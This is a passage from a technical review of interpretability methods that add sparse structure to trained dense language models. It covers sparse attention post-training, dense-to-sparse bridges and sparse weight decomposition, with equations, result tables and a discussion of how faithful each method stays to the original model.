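| Fidelity | Raw agreement | −0.5 | Cohen's kappa | +0.8 |

Neither figure in the normalisation row is clearly different from zero, nor is the figure for raw agreement. Even so, a researcher who changed only one of these choices could have reported that pruning shrinks circuits or that it greatly enlarges them. The order of the images matters because several circuits can reproduce a decision about equally well, and the order affects which one the search finds. Two searches with the same order found circuits of similar size that shared only some of their nodes, so Zhang compares the circuits' sizes rather than which nodes they contain.

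The circuits found also depend on the search target. Zhang searched for circuits that assigned images of one class to an unrelated class, a rule that the model doesn't follow. Circuits with 19 per cent of the dense model's nodes followed this false rule on 92.9 per cent of new images. With random labels, which contain no rule to learn, the figure was only 52.5 per cent, close to chance. Searching for circuits that match the model's own decisions removes the reward for following such false rules.

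A fair test of pruning therefore has to compare the pruned model with a dense model that had the same finetuning. The circuits compared should be equally faithful to their own models, and researchers should count nodes as well as edges. To find out whether training sparse from the start does better, they would also have to train a sparse model with the same architecture, data and number of nonzero weights as the pruned one, then run the same circuit search on both.

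## Adding sparse structure to a trained dense model

Ordinary pruning hasn't made trained networks clearly easier to interpret, and training a sparse language model from the start takes 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as training a dense one. So researchers have looked for other ways to get sparse structure from a capable dense model. One method trains the model further until its attention heads use very few links. Another trains a sparse model beside the dense one and learns to translate between them. A third rewrites the trained weight matrices as products of sparse ones.

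### Closing most of the attention links

An attention head in an ordinary transformer gives every earlier token a positive share of its attention, however small. A person tracing where information comes from therefore has to consider every pair of tokens. Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, add a gate to each pair. If $q_i$ is the query of the token that reads and $k_j$ is the key of the token it reads from, the gate $A_{ij}$ is 1 with probability $\sigma(q_i\cdot k_j)$ and 0 otherwise. The head then computes

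$$\left[A\odot\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)\right]V,$$

where $Q$, $K$ and $V$ hold the queries, keys and values of all the tokens and $d_k$ is the number of channels in a key.

Suppose a query's dot products with three keys are 4, 0 and −4, and each key has 64 channels, as in GPT-2. The ordinary attention shares are 0.506, 0.307 and 0.186. The gates open with probabilities 0.98, 0.5 and 0.02, so the expected number of links is 1.5. If only the first gate opens, the head passes on 0.506 times the first token's value and nothing from the other two. Because the shares no longer have to add up to 1, a head can pass on nothing when none of the tokens are useful.

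The gates use the queries and keys that the model already has, so the trained weights fit the new design without any changes. Further training then minimises the expected number of open gates while holding the language-modelling loss $L$ at or below a target $\tau$:

$$\max_{\lambda>0}\ \min_{\theta}\ \Bigl[\sum_l \mathbb{E}|A_l|+\lambda\,(L-\tau)\Bigr].$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's weights and $|A_l|$ for the number of open gates in layer $l$. When the loss is above the target, $\lambda$ grows and training focuses on prediction; when it is below, $\lambda$ shrinks and training closes more gates. The designer therefore doesn't have to guess how many links can be removed before the loss exceeds the target. An extra term in the loss keeps the model's predictions close to those of the original.

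Draye and colleagues describe the method as retaining the original loss, though in practice they set the targets slightly above it:

| Model | Original loss | Target | Links still open | Time on one H100 GPU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 124 million parameters | 3.48 | 3.50 | 0.22% | 7 days |
| OLMo, 7 billion parameters | 2.25 | 2.29 | 0.44% | 14 days |

Both models finished within 0.01 of their targets, and the sparse OLMo scored close to the original on a range of benchmarks. GPT-2 processed texts of 64 tokens, which allow 2,080 links per head, so keeping 0.22 per cent leaves about five links per head for the whole text. OLMo's texts had 512 tokens, and its heads kept roughly one link per token.

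Sparse attention is easier with short texts, so Draye and colleagues also ran a preliminary test on a one-billion-parameter Llama model with a context window of 8,192 tokens. With about 0.4 per cent of its attention links open, the model found a fact hidden in a long text 91.9 per cent of the time, compared with 91.8 per cent for a dense version trained on the same data.

### Smaller circuits, and what they leave unexplained

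To find circuits, Draye and colleagues replaced the activation of one head or link at a time with its value on a prompt with a different answer. They ranked the heads and links by how much this weakened the model's preference for the right answer. They then froze all but the highest-ranked ones and counted how many they had to keep to preserve 90 per cent of that preference.

The sparse GPT-2 needed 9 heads to copy a sequence of letters, compared with 61 for the original. On the other tasks, which included choosing the right name to end a sentence and a year later than one already mentioned, the sparse models needed 1.4 to 4.5 times fewer heads and 5.4 to 97 times fewer links.

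The drop in links is less impressive than it looks, as with edge counts in pruned networks. Training kept only one link in 455 in GPT-2 and one in 227 in OLMo, while no circuit shrank by more than a factor of 97. The circuits therefore make up a larger share of the remaining links than they did of the original links. The drop in heads is better evidence that the computation has become more concentrated, because training didn't remove any heads outright.

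The ranking scores each part while the rest of the model runs normally, so it is less able than a mask search to produce a circuit that the original model doesn't use. However, Draye and colleagues tried freezing parts at zero and at their averages, and for each model they reported whichever method gave smaller circuits, so two models may have been tested differently.

They also trained cross-layer transcoders on both versions of GPT-2, to trace how one feature affects another through the attention heads. For the prompt 'The opposite of "large" is', five heads in the sparse model carried 80 per cent of the effect of the "large" features on the answer "small", compared with more than forty in the original model. Over ten analyses, the sparse model needed 3.4 times fewer heads and 16.1 times fewer pairs of tokens to account for 90 per cent of an effect. Each analysis of the sparse model took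 minutes instead of hours, because the program could skip every closed link.

Meister and colleagues (2021) had earlier found no sign that sparse attention made models more interpretable. They studied text classifiers and asked whether the positions that receive attention reveal which input words influenced the decision. A token's vector may already contain information from many other words before attention uses it, so a model that attends to only a few positions may still be influenced by many words.

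Draye and colleagues instead measured how many heads and links a behaviour depends on, so both results can be right. A head that reads from a single position is easy to trace, but the vector at that position may still summarise half a sentence. Sparse attention therefore leaves fewer links to trace, but finding out what information they carry takes further work. In the example about "large", Draye and colleagues needed the transcoders' features to tell what the five heads were carrying.

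### Bridges between a dense model and a sparse one

Gao and colleagues leave the dense model unchanged and train a weight-sparse model beside it. Before each attention and MLP layer, they add a bridge between the two models. An encoder $f_i$ maps the dense model's residual stream to the sparse model's, and a decoder $g_i$ maps back. Both are linear, except that the encoder keeps only its largest outputs. This makes the bridge a kind of sparse autoencoder whose features are the sparse model's channels.

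Write $h_i^d$ and $h_i^s$ for the dense and sparse streams before layer $i$, counting attention and MLP layers separately. Write $D_i$ and $S_i$ for everything each model does from that layer to its final predictions, and $y^d$ for the dense model's predictions. Besides the usual language-modelling loss, training minimises three terms:

$$\mathcal{L}_1=\sum_i \mathrm{NMSE}\bigl(f_i(h_i^d),h_i^s\bigr)+\mathrm{NMSE}\bigl(g_i(h_i^s),h_i^d\bigr),$$

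$$\mathcal{L}_2=\sum_i \mathrm{KL}\bigl(y^d,\;S_i(f_i(h_i^d))\bigr),\qquad \mathcal{L}_3=\sum_i \mathrm{KL}\bigl(y^d,\;D_i(g_i(h_i^s))\bigr).$$

The first term is the translation error in each direction, where NMSE is the squared error relative to the size of the target. KL measures how much two sets of predictions differ, and is zero when they are the same. In the second term, the computation starts in the dense model, crosses a bridge and finishes in the sparse model. In the third, it starts in the sparse model and finishes in the dense one. Both of these terms penalize differences from the dense model's predictions.

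The translation error alone would not be enough, because a bridge can have a low error and still lose information that later layers need. Suppose the squares of the numbers in a stream add up to 100, and one channel holds 1 inside a double-quoted string and −1 inside a single-quoted one. A bridge that always puts 0 in that channel has an error of only 1 per cent, but the layers after it no longer have the information needed to choose the right closing quote mark, and this mistake would show up in the mixed runs.

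Ideally, training would include every possible mixture of sparse and dense layers. A four-layer transformer has eight attention and MLP layers in total, which gives $2^8=256$ mixtures. The second and third terms cover only the mixtures that switch from one model to the other once.

Once the bridges are trained, a researcher can change one channel in the sparse model and work out the matching change to the dense one. Let $a_t$ be the channel's activation at token $t$ of the prompt, and $a'_t$ its activation on a prompt with the opposite answer. The edit to the dense model is

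$$\Delta h_t^d=\alpha\,(a'_t-a_t)\,b,$$

where $b$ is the decoder's row for that channel, rescaled to suit the dense model, and $\alpha$ is a strength between 0 and 1. If the channel should go from 2 to −2 and $b$ begins $(0.1,\,-0.2,\,0.05)$, the full edit adds $(-0.4,\,0.8,\,-0.2)$ to the first three dense channels. A change to one sparse channel thus becomes a change spread over the whole dense stream.

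Gao and colleagues ran two tests of this on a four-layer dense model, each with a different bridged sparse model. In the first, the prompt contained a string that began with a double quote. Just before the last attention layer, they edited a channel that records the quote type so that it looked as it would after a single quote. The dense model's probability of closing the string with a single quote rose steeply.

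The second test used a channel that is strongly negative throughout lines beginning with `if`, `while` or `except`, all of which should end in a colon. The prompt ended in `return True`, which should be followed by a new line. Gao and colleagues moved the channel, just before the last MLP layer, towards its value for `while True`. This made the dense model more likely to write a colon, but the probability rose less steeply. They say this is consistent with partly editing the dense model's representation of the line.

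The dense model may use several signals to decide on the colon, of which the edit changed only one. The second bridge may also have been less accurate than the first. Two tests on hand-picked channels can't distinguish between these explanations.

Steering alone also can't show that the two models reach the answer in the same way. An edit that simply pushed the dense model towards single quotes would produce the same result as one that changed its record of the quote type. Adding the same direction to the dense model's activations in text with no open string would help distinguish these two effects, because changing the record should have little effect there.

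With bridges, researchers still have to train a sparse model that performs about as well as the dense one, but they can then test an explanation found in the sparse model on the dense model that people use.

### Writing trained weights as products of sparse matrices

Yan and colleagues need no second model. Their method, sparse weight decomposition (SWD), replaces a dense matrix $W$ with the product of two sparse matrices, $A$ and $B$. In this example each row of $W$ belongs to an input and each column to an output, so the layer computes $hW$ for a row of inputs $h$:

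$$W=\begin{pmatrix}1&-1&2&1\\1&-1&2&1\\2&1&-1&1\\4&2&-2&2\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\1&0\\0&1\\0&2\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&-1&2&1\\2&1&-1&1\end{pmatrix}=AB.$$

All 16 weights in $W$ are nonzero, but the factors have only 12 nonzero weights in total. The columns of $A$ and the rows of $B$ define two new units, which Yan and colleagues call bottleneck units. For the input $(1,2,0,1)$, the units have values 3 and 2, and the output is $3\,(1,-1,2,1)+2\,(2,1,-1,1)=(7,-1,4,5)$, the same as $hW$. The first unit depends only on the first two inputs. A researcher can freeze one unit without changing what the other contributes, and so can search for circuits among the units as they would among neurons.

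Real weight matrices rarely factor so neatly. SWD looks for the best approximation with at most $K$ nonzero weights:

$$\min_{A,B}\ \mathbb{E}_h\,\lVert hW-hAB\rVert^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad\lVert A\rVert_0+\lVert B\rVert_0\le K.$$

The average is over the model's activations on sample text, so the factors mainly need to be accurate on common inputs. Finding the exact optimum is infeasible, so the procedure holds one factor fixed while it adjusts the other and discards small entries, then switches their roles. After 40 such rounds for GPT-2, it fixes both masks and refits the remaining weights in one factor.

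In the main comparison, Yan and colleagues replaced a single matrix in GPT-2 Small, the one that carries the output of layer 8's MLP neurons back to the residual stream. It has 3,072 inputs and 768 outputs. They compared SWD with transcoders for the same matrix, and with a variant of VPD, a method that learns to split a matrix into simple components and to choose which ones each input needs. To make the comparison fair, they required the replacements to raise the model's loss by nearly equal amounts, within 0.001 nats of one another:

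| Replacement | Text used to fit it | Rise in the model's loss |
|---|---|---|
| SWD with half as many weights | 16,384 tokens | 0.0009 |
| Transcoder with 3,072 features | 2.0 million tokens | 0.0005 |
| Transcoder with 12,288 features | 2.0 million tokens | 0.0010 |
| VPD variant | 4.2 million tokens | 0.0009 |

At this matched fidelity, SWD's circuits had substantially fewer edges on all four tasks. This was true both when the circuit had to preserve the model's behaviour and when removing it had to damage that behaviour by a given amount.

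A sparser version of SWD, with a quarter as many weights as the original matrix, had 12,303 edges in its circuit for choosing a later year when frozen units were set to zero. The narrower transcoder's circuit had 184,320 edges, about 15 times as many. But this version of SWD was less faithful to the original model, raising the loss by 0.0083, about 16 times as much as the transcoder did.

Much of the difference comes from the number of connections per unit. A transcoder feature has 3,840 connections, one to every input and output, so a circuit with 184,320 edges has only 48 features. A unit in the sparser SWD has 768 connections on average. If the selected units are typical, the smaller circuit contains about 16 of them, a third as many units as the transcoder circuit, each with a fifth as many connections.

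A unit with 768 connections is still far harder to interpret than a neuron with about four weights, like those in Gao and colleagues' sparsest models. The circuit also lies inside a single matrix, while the rest of GPT-2 runs as usual and remains unexplained.

To test whether sparsity was responsible for the smaller circuits, Yan and colleagues also factored the matrix exactly in two ways that leave both factors dense. The circuits from these dense factorizations needed more edges than SWD's, although on some tasks they needed no more units. When they replaced a whole MLP layer instead of one matrix, SWD's circuits often had fewer edges, but in several comparisons an ordinary transcoder did as well or better.

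The test probably makes every method's circuits look too small, because Yan and colleagues froze the unused units at their average over the task's own examples. Those averages can contain information that the examples share. Gao and colleagues averaged over general text instead. The comparison between methods is fair because all of them were tested the same way, but the absolute sizes are less reliable.

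The method runs easily on larger models. In Qwen3.5-27B, 2,048 tokens of text were enough for SWD to replace one matrix with essentially no change in loss, and its circuits again had fewer edges. But a single matrix has little influence on the loss of so large a model, so this result is weak evidence of what would happen if SWD replaced every matrix.

Yan and colleagues replaced all 48 attention and MLP matrices in GPT-2 Small, keeping about 32 per cent as many weights. The errors accumulated, and the loss came to 3.90. They then trained the remaining weights on 16.4 million tokens, with the masks fixed, and the loss fell to 3.44. A sparse model they trained from scratch, with the same dimensions and almost exactly the same number of weights, reached 3.45 after 2.9 billion tokens. SWD used less than 1 per cent as much text, not counting the text OpenAI had already used to train GPT-2.

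On two of the four tasks, the two models' circuits were about equally good for their size. On the other two, removing the circuit from the model trained from scratch barely hurt its performance. That model may not have learned those two tasks well, because Yan and colleagues evaluated it a little over halfway through its planned training. It also kept nearly a third of its weights, so the comparison doesn't show how SWD compares with a model that keeps one weight in a thousand.

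There is little evidence so far that the units mean something to a person. Yan and colleagues examined six units from the circuit for choosing a later year by giving a language model the passages that activated each unit most. Four seemed to respond to numbers, quantities or measurements, which suits the task. But the passages came from a sample of only 2,048 tokens, and most of the published excerpts are about lobsters, with phrases such as "a carapace length of 15 mm". In such a text, a unit that responds to something else could easily look like a measurement detector.

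### Identifying the connections a model could lose

If researchers could reliably identify the interference weights in a dense model, they could delete them and keep the useful structure. Anthropic's *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* gives each connection two scores for identifying interference weights.

Effectiveness measures how much a weight changes the model's predictions, for better or worse. If $a$ lists what the weight adds to the score of every possible next token, and $p$ lists the model's probabilities for those tokens, the effectiveness is

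$$\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[\mathrm{Var}_p(a)\bigr].$$

For a weight that adds an amount $a$ to the score of just one token, the variance is $a^2p(1-p)$. Suppose one weight adds 3 to a token with a probability of one in a million, and another adds 1 to a token with a probability of 0.1. Their effectiveness is 0.0000045 and 0.045 nats, respectively. The larger weight has a ten-thousandth of the effect because other parts of the model have already made its token very unlikely. In the real model, the connection from "IN" to "utions" was about a thousandth as effective as the most effective connections from the same token.

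Helpfulness is the average rise in the loss when the weight is removed, so a harmful weight has a negative score. It measures what matters most, but estimating it takes a lot of compute because a typical weight helps on some tokens and hurts on others, and it takes a lot of text to tell which effect is larger. The researchers estimated effectiveness for all 331 million virtual weights on about 537 million tokens, but measured helpfulness across the model only on a random sample of weights, using a billion tokens.

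A weight's size was a poor guide to either score. The largest connections from a feature for Chinese text were helpful, but the largest from a feature for French word endings connected it to Arabic script and were ineffective or harmful. Ranking weights by effectiveness worked better. The top-ranked weights were overwhelmingly helpful and about ten times as effective as any harmful weight. Further down the ranking, helpful and harmful weights were mixed, so no cutoff would remove only the harmful ones.

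Removing the least effective 85 per cent of the virtual weights raised the loss by 0.1 nats, ten times the increase from removing 70 per cent. About 50 million virtual weights remain, 17 times the number of parameters in the original model.

SWD doesn't solve the interference problem either. When Yan and colleagues factored the output matrix of every MLP layer in GPT-2 Small, they obtained 9,208 usable units, which all write to the same 768 residual channels. Sparse factors reduce the connections inside each matrix, but units with unrelated roles must still share channels. Gao and colleagues suggest that a sparse model bridged to a dense one could help researchers study interference weights, because it would show which connections are necessary for the computation when features are less crowded.

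### What remains true of the original model

None of the three methods guarantees that the sparse version behaves like the original on every input. They differ in which parts of the original they leave unchanged.

| Method | The original's weights | What the method enforces | What is only approximate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse attention | Changed by further training | An average loss near the target | Individual predictions and the way the model computes them |
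| Bridges | Unchanged | Nothing exactly | The translation, and the match between the two computations |
| SWD, one matrix | One matrix replaced | All other weights stay the same | The output of the replaced matrix |
| SWD, all matrices, then further training | All attention and MLP matrices replaced | The masks stay fixed | Nearly everything the model computes |

A small rise in average loss can hide large changes on individual tokens. The sparse OLMo's target allows a rise of 0.04 nats per token. That could be a tiny rise on every token, or a rise of 4 nats on one token in a hundred, which is enough to cut the probability of the right token from 50 per cent to 1 per cent. The extra term that keeps predictions close to the original model's makes the second case less likely but doesn't rule it out.

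Sparse attention also changes how the model works. When Draye and colleagues compared the most important heads for two tasks in the sparse and original GPT-2, only 40 to 50 per cent were the same. Among individual links, the overlap was 5 to 10 per cent, compared with 2 to 5 per cent for heads paired at random. They regard this change as the purpose of the method, which is meant to replace a tangled computation with a simpler one. But a circuit found in the sparse GPT-2 may not accurately describe the original. This matters less if people use the sparse version, which is realistic when its loss is almost the same.

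SWD stays closest to the original when it replaces one matrix, and researchers can check the remaining error on any input by comparing $hAB$ with $hW$. But the error in the weights is large. In the GPT-2 matrix with a quarter as many weights, the difference between $AB$ and $W$ was 41.5 per cent as large as $W$, measured by the square root of the summed squares. A version of SWD that fits the weights alone, without sample text, reduced this to 36.6 per cent but damaged the model's predictions more. The standard version evidently gets its low loss by being accurate on common activations and inaccurate on rare ones, so an explanation based on it is least reliable for unusual inputs.

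The further training that repairs a fully factored model weakens its link to GPT-2 again. This training rewards predicting the correct next token but not agreeing with GPT-2, so the weights can drift towards a different solution with the same loss. Training the factors to match GPT-2's predictions, as the bridges do, would at least penalise that drift.
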